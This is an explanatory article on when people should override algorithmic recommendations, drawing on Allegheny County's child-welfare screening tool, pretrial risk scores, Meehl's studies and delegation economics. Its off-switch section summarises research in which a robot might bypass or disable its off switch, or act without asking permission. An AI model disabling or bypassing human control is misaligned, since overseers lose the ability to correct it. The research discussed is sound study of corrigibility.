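# Human override of algorithmic decisions: who should have the final say, and within what limits

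## What does it mean to override an algorithm?

A human override is a final decision by a person that differs from the action an algorithm recommended for the same case. Courts, employers, welfare agencies and retailers use statistical models to rank people or set prices, and many of them let an official or employee depart from the result. That person may know something that is not in the data, but may also be tired, prejudiced or wrong, so somebody has to decide whose answer stands when the two differ. The override right is the authority to make an override stand, within any limits placed on that authority.

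A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that estimates how likely the person is to return to court and avoid a new arrest. According to the leaflet *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the local court system may attach recommended release conditions to these scores. But the judge also hears both lawyers, considers the person's circumstances, and makes the decision.

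Hiring works similarly at firms that test applicants. Software rates applicants on their answers, and the firm asks managers to hire the highest-rated ones. A manager who has met the candidates overrides the rating when she picks somebody lower down. She may have noticed a skill that the test does not measure, or she may have liked a candidate because he went to her old school.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call-screening staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a model that produces a risk score for each report. A high score weighs in favour of investigation but does not trigger one automatically, contrary to some accounts.

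### From a phone call to an outcome

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out the steps for scoring a call in a review of research on the tool. After a caller describes an incident, the call screener checks the account against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and generates the score. The model uses the county's linked administrative records to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from the home within two years, and converts the estimate into a whole number from 1 to 20.

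A score is a prediction, and it becomes a recommendation when the county attaches a cutoff and an action to it. Under the rules in the 2024 review, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol", and the case software preselects investigation, which staff call screening in. A score of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven triggers a "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects screening out, which means closing the report without an investigation. An intake supervisor overrides the recommendation by changing either default, which the department says supervisors do regularly.

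Once a report is screened in, investigators decide whether to open a case without seeing the score, and a judge decides on any removal. If a report is screened out, no investigation follows to show whether the supervisor was right.

Several other human choices shape the result without being overrides. The county chose the cutoffs and what the tool would predict. The first version also predicted whether a family would be the subject of another call, but the department dropped that target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse. Such choices affect every case, whereas an override changes one. Staff also can't override a score that carries no recommended action. A report that triggers neither protocol comes with a score but no default, so a screener who ignores the score isn't overriding anything. For some calls, screeners have no discretion, because regulations require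 an investigation of any allegation of bodily injury or sexual abuse.

Published accounts disagree about how binding the high scores are. An older version of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, stated that staff must investigate calls above the threshold for "mandatory screen in". *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) likewise describes screening-in above certain thresholds as automatic. But the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explained that supervisors could override the "mandatory" label at their discretion and that the department documented and reviewed the overrides. By the county's own figures, staff investigated only 61 percent of the referrals with that label between August 2016 and November 2018, while the first version of the tool was in use. The current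 version of the web page gives no thresholds and presents the score as support for professional judgement. The 2024 protocols are therefore the best guide to the present rule, though the county may have changed them since.

### Kinds of override right

An agency can divide authority between a model and a person in several ways. The table illustrates each with a maltreatment call, but the examples do not describe Allegheny's practice.

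| Arrangement | What the person may do | What happens to a high-scoring call |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing | An investigation always follows |
| Non-binding advice | Choose either action for any reason | The screener reads the score and decides |
| Veto | Stop the recommended action | An investigation follows unless a supervisor blocks it |
| One-directional override | Depart from the recommendation towards one action only | Staff may add investigations but may not cancel this one |
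| Override with a reason or approval | Depart after giving a written reason or getting a superior's consent | The screener must persuade a supervisor before closing the call |
| Override budget | Depart in a fixed number of cases per period | The screener may close it, but only ten such calls a year |

When there are only two possible actions, a veto over an algorithm's recommendation gives a person the same formal power as receiving it as non-binding advice, since blocking an investigation is the same as choosing not to investigate. But if nobody acts, a recommendation subject to veto goes ahead, while advice leaves the decision unmade. When there are more than two possible actions, the formal powers also differ. A shop manager with a veto over a suggested price can refuse it, but the veto doesn't include the right to set another.

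One-directional rules suit settings where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The *Pretrial Risk Assessment Primer* (2019) recommends something close to such a rule. It advises that a risk score should never lead to detention without a hearing, at which the state carries a higher burden of proof. This protects against wrongful detention but not wrongful release.

A person who must give reasons or get approval is still formally free to override the algorithm, but doing so takes more work. During the first years of the Allegheny tool, a call worker could screen in a top-scoring call alone but needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports in its 2024 review that some screeners later told interviewers they were reluctant to do the extra work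 of disagreeing with the score. A budget for overrides discourages them in a different way, because a manager with three exceptions left this year has a reason to save them for the candidates she feels surest about.

Real systems mix these forms. Under Allegheny's 2024 rules, the algorithm's output is in effect advice for reports outside the two protocols, and a supervisor can veto it for reports inside them. Asking whether there is "a human in the loop" misses most of these differences, including who the human is.

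### Facts, aims and thresholds

Economists analyse such arrangements as a relationship between a principal and a decision-maker. The principal, here the county but elsewhere a court system or an employer, sets the rules. The decision-maker sees the algorithm's recommendation and may depart from it. Delegation means letting the decision-maker choose, either freely or from a restricted set of actions. The decision-maker may have private information, meaning facts about the case that neither the algorithm nor the principal has. There may also be misalignment, a difference in aims that would lead the principal and the decision-maker to choose differently on the same facts. Xu gives the example of a social worker who notices context that the algorithm cannot use, but who investigates too rarely because investigations are burdensome to him.

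The two interact as in this invented example. Suppose the county regards a missed danger as nine times as bad as a needless investigation. If *p* is the probability that the child is in danger, an investigation is worthwhile when 9 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 10 percent. This is the county's action threshold, the probability above which it prefers to investigate. A screener with a heavy caseload regards a missed danger as only four times as bad, so her threshold is 20 percent. The range between 10 and 20 percent is the disagreement interval, where the county wants an investigation and she does not.

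In the first of two example calls, the score implies a risk of 8 percent, so the recommendation is to screen out. But the caller mentions a detail that is three times as common in dangerous homes as in safe ones. This raises the odds from 8:92 to 24:92, a probability of about 21 percent. That is the screener's posterior, the probability she assigns after taking the new information into account. Because it is above both thresholds, she overrides the recommendation, and the county would have done the same had it heard the call.

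On the second call, the score implies 15 percent, the recommendation is to investigate, and the caller adds nothing of note. The screener closes the report because 15 percent is below her own threshold of 20 percent. She has no new information about the case, so her override replaces the county's aims with her own.

In the county's files, the two cases look much alike. Each shows a recommendation, a different final decision, and perhaps a line about professional judgement, but the county cannot observe what the screener believed after weighing the evidence. This is the central difficulty with override rights, because a rule that allows the first override will often allow the second, and a rule strict enough to block the second may block both. Even a screener who fully shares the county's aims can override wrongly, because she can mishear a caller or give a vivid detail too much weight.

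Allegheny's records from before the tool suggest that staff made large errors. Researchers scored past referrals with the model and found that staff had screened out about one in four of the highest-risk children and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases. Later events also suggest large errors, which matters because judging staff by the model's ranking alone would be circular. According to 2019 figures from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, nine in ten of the highest-risk children whom staff screened out were the subject of another call within two years, and half of those whom staff screened in went into foster care. One percent of the lowest-risk cases that staff investigated led to a placement.

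### Following too much and following too little

One way a person with an override right can fail is through automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation despite available information that shows it to be wrong. It includes errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where the person acts on a mistaken flag. The classic evidence comes from aviation. De-Arteaga and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to rely on automated cues instead of actively searching for information.

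Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong, even when the tool is more accurate than the person. In the same review, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite the finding that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake. They also suggest that the type of task matters. Research on automation bias has focused on diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while research on aversion has focused on forecasts of behaviour, where every method makes frequent mistakes. Bail, hiring and child protection all involve such forecasts.

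People who reject an algorithm's scores need not object to algorithms in general, however. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found no principled resistance to the tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, and said this was because the algorithm leaned too heavily on history and lacked context. They were claiming to have private information, which may often be true, but a caseworker who was merely attached to a first impression could make the same claim.

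A software fault in Allegheny gave researchers a rare chance to see which failure dominated in real work. For part of the tool's early life, some inputs came through wrongly, often as zeros, so screeners saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done up to December 2017. Staff screened in 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The contrast was sharper where the fault had made a family look safer than it should have. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, against around 30 percent of the rest. When investigators followed up, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

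That is good evidence that staff did not obey the tool blindly. They did not ignore it either, since their decisions moved closer to the model's scores after it arrived. It is weaker evidence that they could spot any kind of mistake. The gap of nine percentage points on the wrongly labelled calls is modest, and below the top scores staff showed no comparable ability to detect overestimates. Staff could also still see the correct records in the county's data system, which other decision-makers may not be able to do, so part of what they knew was information the model should have had too. They had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who start afterwards would catch the same errors.

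## When does a person know something worth acting on?

Researchers use the term "broken-leg case" when a person knows a rare, decisive fact that a model lacks. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 percent, but the forecaster has just heard that the professor broke his leg. Any sensible forecaster would disregard the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

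Meehl also warned that people see exceptions like the broken leg too often. His evidence came from studies comparing experts with simple formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* transcribes passages in which Meehl counted 16 to 20 such studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. In a 1996 preface, he cited a review of 136 studies, no more than 5 percent of which found the expert's informal judgement more accurate.

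Having more facts than the formula did not make the experts more accurate. In one early study, university counsellors predicted the grades of 162 first-year students using an interview, a personality inventory and several extra test results. They did no better than a clerk who put two numbers into an equation.

An expert who is less accurate than a formula overall might still improve on it sometimes, and another of Meehl's examples comes closer to testing that. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a formula based on school rank and an aptitude test. When counsellors saw the formula's prediction first, they still tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Seeing the formula's table did bring the weaker counsellors up to the level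 of the better ones.

These studies provide little evidence about real broken legs. They report averages over a few hundred ordinary cases, which may not have included a single decisive exception, and Meehl noted that nearly all of them tested predictions of the same three outcomes: success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. They do show that an hour's conversation can produce many details that people mistake for exceptions.

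### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' rule gives a way to tell the two apart. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is when the event in question is going to happen as when it is not. To update a probability, convert it into odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio. If *s* is the probability implied by the algorithm's score and *t* is the action threshold, new evidence justifies reversing a recommendation not to act only if

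likelihood ratio ≥ [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*].

With a threshold of 0.5, the first bracket equals 1. Overriding a score of 0.30 then requires a likelihood ratio of at least 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. The minimum rises to 9 for a score of 0.10 and 19 for a score of 0.05. So the further a score is from the cutoff, the stronger a person's reason for overriding it has to be.

The threshold also matters. In the earlier example of a maltreatment call with a score of 8 percent, the caller's detail needed a ratio of only 1.3 to reach the county's threshold of 10 percent, but 2.9 to reach the screener's threshold of 20 percent. Its ratio was 3, so it only just cleared the screener's threshold.

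The same rule applies in the other direction. To reverse the forecast about the professor, the evidence must be at least nine times as common on nights when he stays at home as on nights when he goes to the cinema. Suppose he has broken his leg, and one in fifty people in his position would still go. The odds of his going fall from 9:1 to 1:49, a likelihood ratio of 441. That is so far above nine that nobody needs to calculate it to reverse the forecast.

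Most evidence is much weaker than this. Suppose a screener hears a child crying in the background of a call, and that this happens in 60 percent of calls about dangerous homes and 40 percent of calls about safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a score of 10 percent rises only to 14 percent. People readily ask how well a detail fits the story they fear. They less readily think to ask how often it occurs when nothing is wrong, which matters just as much.

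### Counting the same fact twice

This multiplication assumes that the person's evidence and the algorithm's score are independent once we know whether the home is dangerous. Among dangerous homes, those with the detail must not tend to score higher or lower than those without it, and the same must hold among safe homes. Otherwise, the correct ratio compares how common the detail is in dangerous and safe homes with the same score.

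A person who reviews the same file that a model used can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a family's score is 0.30, or odds of 3:7, and the score already reflects an earlier complaint with a likelihood ratio of 3. The screener reads about the complaint, is rightly worried by it, and multiplies the odds by 3 again. Her odds become 9:7, a probability of 56 percent, and she overrides the model. But the complaint was already included in the score, so the right probability is still 30 percent.

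Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. In their model, the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how much the recommendation adds to what the person already knows, so a highly accurate recommendation may add little if it mostly repeats the person's own evidence.

Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the correlation between the two. They concluded that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

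In a later study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own evidence rather than because they distrusted the AI. The best policy in that study automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. This fits the likelihood-ratio rule, since ordinary evidence can seldom overturn a confident score. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added almost no further benefit.

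### What the right to override is worth

The likelihood-ratio rule applies to one case at a time, but a principal has to decide whether to grant the right before knowing which cases will come up. For a decision-maker who shares the principal's aims, the value of the right has a simple formula. Let *u* be the payoff from the action that the algorithm proposes, and let refusing it pay 0. Without overrides, the principal must either always act or always refuse, and gets the larger of the average payoff and zero. With a perfect override, the person lets the action through whenever *u* is positive and blocks it otherwise. The value of the right is the difference:

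E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0),

where E means the average over cases. This can't be negative, because a person who is never wrong and wants what the principal wants will leave a good recommendation alone.

Suppose that the payoff *u* from acting is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Always acting yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A person who blocks every harmful action and no good ones raises the yield to 7, so the right to override is worth 6. If she instead misjudges 20 percent of cases of each kind, she allows 80 percent of the good actions and 20 percent of the harmful ones, for a yield of 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4. Her overrides improve on always acting as long as her error rate is below 6/13, or about 46 percent.

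That tolerance exists because three in ten of the algorithm's proposals do harm. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for a better algorithm, where one proposal in twenty does harm.

| | 30% of proposals harmful | 5% of proposals harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 1 | 8.5 |
| Perfect override | 7 | 9.5 |
| Override with 20% errors | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Error rate at which the right stops paying | 46% | 9.5% |

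The reviewer who added 3.4 to the first algorithm takes 1.1 away from the second, although she is no worse at her job. The second algorithm proposes so few harmful actions that most of the ones she blocks are good. Meehl's warning applies for the same reason, because when broken legs are rare, even someone fairly good at spotting them will raise mostly false alarms.

The reviewer does damage only if she relies on her impression alone, and she could avoid the loss by combining it with the algorithm's record. An impression of harm that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies the odds of harm by 4. At these payoffs, an action is worth blocking only if the probability of harm exceeds one in three. Her impression raises that probability from 30 to 63 percent with the first algorithm, but from 5 to only 17 percent with the second, so she should let the second algorithm's action go ahead.

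Reviewing also takes time, which the formula leaves out. If each review took time worth 4 units, the override with 20 percent errors would no longer be worth having, even with the first algorithm.

### The off-switch game

AI researchers arrived at the same calculation by asking whether a machine would let its user switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or announce the action and wait for the user to allow it or press the switch. The robot is designed to maximise the user's payoff, but only the user knows what the action is worth to her.

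The robot's incentive to wait is the expected payoff from waiting minus the payoff from the better of its other two options. If the user is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when it benefits her, the value-of-override formula gives this incentive. In the example above, the robot expects to gain 6 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational user the incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability both to the action being good and to it being bad.

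The result requires the user's choice to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning operated the switch instead of a person, waiting would never be better than the robot's best alternative. In the example, letting a random half of actions go ahead would yield 0.5, compared with 1 for always acting. The result also requires the robot to be uncertain about what its user wants. Otherwise it has nothing to learn from her, so it gains nothing by waiting if she is perfectly rational and loses by waiting if she makes mistakes.

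To study human error, the paper assumes a user who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth *U* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more erratic choices. With β set at 10, she blocks 27 percent of the good actions but allows only 12 percent of the harmful ones, where more is at stake. She makes slightly more mistakes in total than a user who errs in a flat 20 percent of cases, but the result is the same, about 4.4.

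If the robot's beliefs about the payoff follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the user) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

Responsiveness here means how much more likely the user is to allow an action as its value to her rises. The user makes a correction when she reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections aren't random, and the second is what it would lose from them if they were. Waiting for the user's decision is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the user is discerning. The paper's counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

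Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants is more likely to wait but produces less value for the user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. A designer therefore cannot secure obedience just by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can learn about the user's wishes only from the off switch. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, instead of assuming a bell curve and a particular model of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

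### When each side knows part of the facts

The original off-switch game assumes that the user knows everything relevant, which call screeners and judges seldom do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. It still assumes that both sides want the same outcome, that the human is rational, that asking carries no penalty, and that they play only once.

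In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has code meant to delete a user's files. The user runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The code is compatible with either version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
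|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. This gives the pair an average payoff of 1 across the four combinations. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. Running legacy code risks a loss of only 1, and the user can still veto the modern code when it would crash, which prevents a loss of 5. So even a rational user whose assistant wants exactly what she wants can be better off without a veto over everything.

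If either side's observations add nothing to what the other side already knows, the better-informed side can make every decision, even if neither side knows the full situation. This is why the robot in the original game could always wait.

Between the extremes, Garber and colleagues construct counterintuitive cases where giving the human more information, or the AI less, makes it optimal for the AI to defer *less* often. Full communication removes this complication. If the assistant could show the user which code it had, she could decide every case herself and the pair would average 2. Similarly, a screen that shows a human decision-maker what went into the score would let her combine that information with what she knows.

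### Testing for private information

The calculations so far assume that the person has information the algorithm lacks. A principal needs to find out whether this is true of its own staff, and can't do so just by comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's. An expert may know an important fact that the algorithm lacks and still predict less accurately, because they use the rest of the information crudely. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome depends on two factors. The algorithm has a precise measurement of the first factor only, while the expert observes both but registers only whether each is high or low. Under some natural assumptions, the algorithm predicts much better, even though only the expert has any information about the second factor.

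Their test instead uses cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart. Suppose a doctor admitted one patient to hospital and sent home another with the same recorded data. If she relied only on that data and whim, her choice between them was effectively random. If she had noticed something real that the data left out, the patient she admitted is more likely to be the one who turned out to need it.

The procedure has four steps:

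1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly so.
2. Measure how far the experts' decisions were from the actual outcomes.
3. Swap the two decisions within each pair with probability one half, measure the error again, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, the experts probably used information that was not in the data.

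Suppose a doctor admitted one patient from each of ten pairs, and in each pair only one patient needed a bed. If she chose the right patient in nine pairs, tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well only about 1% of the time.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals use a standard risk score with nine inputs to help decide which of these patients to admit. The score was arguably more accurate than the physicians' decisions, but the test gave strong evidence that the physicians were using valuable information that the score lacked. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have concluded that it could safely ignore its physicians' judgment.

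Whether a person's knowledge counts as private depends on the data used for matching. An analyst who matches cases on an algorithm's score tests whether people add anything to that score. If she matches on everything in the records, she tests whether they add anything beyond what any algorithm could learn from those records. The Allegheny screeners who spotted faulty scores might pass the first test and fail the second, since they could see the correct records.

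The test has weaknesses. Exact matches are scarce in rich data, and pairing cases that differ slightly raises the risk of a false positive. Using more pairs gives the test more power but usually means accepting worse matches. A pattern in the workload could also be mistaken for insight. If the doctors who admit most freely happen to work the shifts when the sickest patients arrive, their decisions will track outcomes even if they noticed nothing. The analyst also needs to know the outcome for both members of a pair. This is a serious obstacle in studying judges, because the analyst can see whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases him.

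The test is harder to interpret when a decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, who decide which students to help, and examines whether their actions predict students' later outcomes after accounting for the administrative data. This link must exist if the advisers are targeting their help expertly, but it doesn't prove that they are, because the help itself may have changed the outcomes.

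Passing the test also doesn't show whether people use their information well. The physicians knew something useful, but their decisions were still arguably less accurate than the score.

### One weight for every case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong identify one way people waste what they know. They hypothesize that people form their own prediction and then average it with the algorithm's, always giving the algorithm the same weight, even when they have information the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

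Splitting the difference between a manager's forecast and an algorithm's can produce errors in both directions. Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units, which is correct for an ordinary week. The manager habitually guesses 20 too high, so she forecasts 120, and the average is 110. The next week, a street festival will add 60 sales, but the algorithm doesn't account for it and still forecasts 100. The manager forecasts 180, and the average is 140, when the right answer is 160. Her habitual error pulled the average too high in the first week, while in the second the average gave too little weight to what she knew about the festival. No fixed weighting of the two forecasts would have been right in both weeks.

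In the first of three experiments, online participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to the algorithm's predictions. Much as hypothesized, they followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

The second experiment tested feature transparency, the researchers' term for telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, even if its workings remain hidden. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm, and their prediction error fell by 25 percent. In the third experiment, an intervention steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart, and error fell by 34 percent.

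These changes are easy to make and have large effects, but forecasting sales is simpler than deciding whether a child is in danger. A forecaster can adjust a sales forecast by any amount, while a screener has to choose between two actions. She also has to weigh facts whose importance is much harder to estimate than a festival's.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives independent support for asking people what they know instead of what they predict. It compares two questions that a firm might ask an employee whose answer will feed into an algorithm: what she forecasts, and how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information that she has and it does not use. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that the second question leads to more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error. In the shop, that question would capture the 60 extra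 sales without the manager's habit of guessing high.

Meehl had come across a similar division of labour, in which judges were good at noticing things but a formula was better at combining them. In one study that Pollock transcribes, skilled judges read interview notes and rated fairly complex features of each case. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the outcomes with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47. When the same judges predicted the outcomes themselves from the same notes, they did no better than chance.

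An agency could apply this by having staff record the new fact and leaving the calculation to the software. But someone must still estimate how much a rare fact, such as a broken leg, matters, because no data exist on it. The method also relies on people to report honestly what they know, and a decision-maker whose aims differ from the principal's may have reason not to.

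## Who should decide when the informed person has different aims?

A principal that lacks a fact could keep the decision and ask the person who knows it. But if their aims differ, that person gains by giving a biased answer.

Suppose a county decides how many hours of home help to give each family. A family may need anything from 0 to 100 hours, and the county considers every figure equally likely. The caseworker knows the exact need but always wants to give 10 hours more than the county would. If the county believed her, she would report a need of 50 as 60. If it expected this and subtracted 10, she would report 70, and the county would have to subtract 20. However much the county subtracts, she gains by inflating her report by 10 hours more than that, so the county can never rely on an exact figure from her.

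Economists call such reports cheap talk, because making a false one carries no penalty. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through this kind of case, building on Crawford and Sobel (1982), and shows that vague reports can still be credible. In the example, the caseworker can credibly tell the county whether the need is below or above 30 hours, and the county responds with 15 hours or 65, the middle of each range. If the need is exactly 30, she would like to give 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the need is any lower, she prefers 15, because 65 would be too generous even for her. She therefore has no reason to lie about the range, but with a bias of 10 hours, no more precise report is credible.

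The county's average squared error is then 308, equivalent to missing by about 18 hours. Giving every family 50 hours without asking is worse, with an average squared error of 833, equivalent to missing by about 29 hours.

### Handing over the decision

The county could instead let the caseworker set the hours. She would give every family 10 hours too many, for a squared error of 100, about a third of the error from asking her. Asking her would remove that excess on average, but it would lose most of her information, which delegation uses in full.

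Dessein (2000), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, made the general case for giving up control to use what people in an organisation know, and the version published in 2002 became the standard comparison of delegation with advice. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, summarise its main result, which is that delegating the decision is better than listening to advice when both sides know the bias and the conflict is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. As the bias shrinks, the loss from delegation falls much faster than the loss from vague reports. If the caseworker wanted to give only one extra hour, the squared error would be 1 with delegation and 33 with advice.

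In the home-help example, asking yields some information when the bias is below 25 hours, but delegating is better. Between 25 and about 29 hours, no report is credible, but delegating is still better than giving every family 50 hours. Above about 29 hours, the county should keep the decision. This threshold is the standard deviation of the families' needs, which measures the county's uncertainty, so the county should delegate only when the bias is smaller than that uncertainty.

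A good algorithm reduces that uncertainty, and so reduces how much bias is worth tolerating. Suppose a model narrows one family's need to between 40 and 60 hours. Giving 50 hours now has an average squared error of only about 33, while the caseworker's extra 10 hours still give a squared error of 100. The county should stop delegating to her, even though her knowledge and bias haven't changed.

The gain from delegation also depends on the county letting her choices stand. If she sets 60 hours, the county can work out that the family needs 50 and will be tempted to cut the extra 10. Once she expects cuts, she will pad her figures, and they will again be reports to the county rather than decisions. A limit that the county fixes in advance, such as a cap on hours, avoids this problem.

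### Yes-or-no decisions

Bail, hiring and call screening mostly offer two options, which changes the comparison. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies a principal who must accept or reject a project after consulting an expert who leans towards acceptance. If she has no evidence of her own and the expert's bias is small, she follows his recommendation because the projects he recommends are good enough on average, even though she knows they will include some she would have rejected. The outcome is the same as if she had let him decide.

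If the adviser's bias is so large that the principal ignores him, keeping the decision is better than delegating it. The formal right to the last word then matters only as protection against a strongly biased adviser. *Accept or Reject?* attributes the contrast with Dessein to the number of available actions. The county could cut ten hours from a caseworker's figure, and her fear of this made her reports vague, but a yes-or-no recommendation can't be partly adjusted. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) finds the same equivalence between keeping the decision and delegating it when the two sides hold different beliefs, and the principal always does best to follow the recommendation.

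Garfagnini and colleagues also find that asking an expert for advice works better than delegating the decision when the principal has private evidence. She can ask for a graded opinion, such as weak, fair or strong, and combine it with what she knows, whereas an expert who takes over the decision can only guess at her evidence. An algorithm's score usually isn't private evidence, because judges and call screeners see it too, so the principal has nothing to add to what they know.

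### When a person improves on the algorithm

Xu's model covers this last situation. The choice is between acting on the algorithm's prediction and letting a better-informed person decide. In terms of a maltreatment call, it runs as follows:

1. The home is either dangerous (state 1) or safe (state 0), and the county can investigate (action 1) or close the report (action 0).
2. The algorithm's public signal gives everyone the same probability of danger, the public posterior.
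3. The county either acts on that probability or delegates the decision to the screener.
4. If it delegates, the screener also receives a private signal, which is either worrying or reassuring. It moves her to a higher or lower posterior, and she then chooses the action.

The county and the screener both want to investigate dangerous homes and leave safe ones alone, but they weigh the two mistakes differently. Suppose that, for the county, investigating a dangerous home has a value of 0.6, investigating a safe one has a value of −0.4, and closing a report has a value of 0. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected value of investigating is 0.6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.4, so the county's action threshold is 0.4. Suppose the screener's threshold is 0.6 because investigations are a burden to her. The disagreement interval then runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

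Under Xu's Proposition 1, delegation makes the county strictly better off if and only if the lower of the screener's two possible posteriors is below the disagreement interval and the higher is above it. Here that means below 0.4 and above 0.6.

The proof starts with the case where both posteriors are on the same side of the screener's threshold. She then does the same thing whatever she learns, and the county could have done that itself. So delegation can help only if she investigates after a worrying signal and closes the report after a reassuring one. Her higher posterior is then above 0.6, and the county agrees with the investigation. If her lower posterior is below 0.4, the county also agrees with the closure. She then makes the same decisions the county would have made with her information, and no fixed action could do as well. But if her lower posterior is between 0.4 and 0.6, the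 county would have investigated after either signal, so it does better by investigating every time without involving her. The same argument applies, with the directions reversed, to a screener who is keener to investigate than the county.

At a public posterior of 0.5, investigating directly yields 0.10. Suppose the screener's private signal moves her posterior to 0.2 or 0.8, which are equally likely because the posteriors must average 0.5. She investigates the half of cases at 0.8, each worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so delegation yields 0.20. If her signal instead moves her posterior to 0.45 or 0.65, only one case in four reaches 0.65. She investigates only those cases, each worth 0.25, so delegation yields 0.0625. The county would also have gained 0.05 from investigating each of the remaining cases.

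The two posteriors must therefore be further apart than the two thresholds, which Xu states as a corollary. That distance alone is not enough, because one posterior can still fall between the thresholds. For example, posteriors of 0.45 and 0.70 are further apart than thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.45 is between the thresholds.

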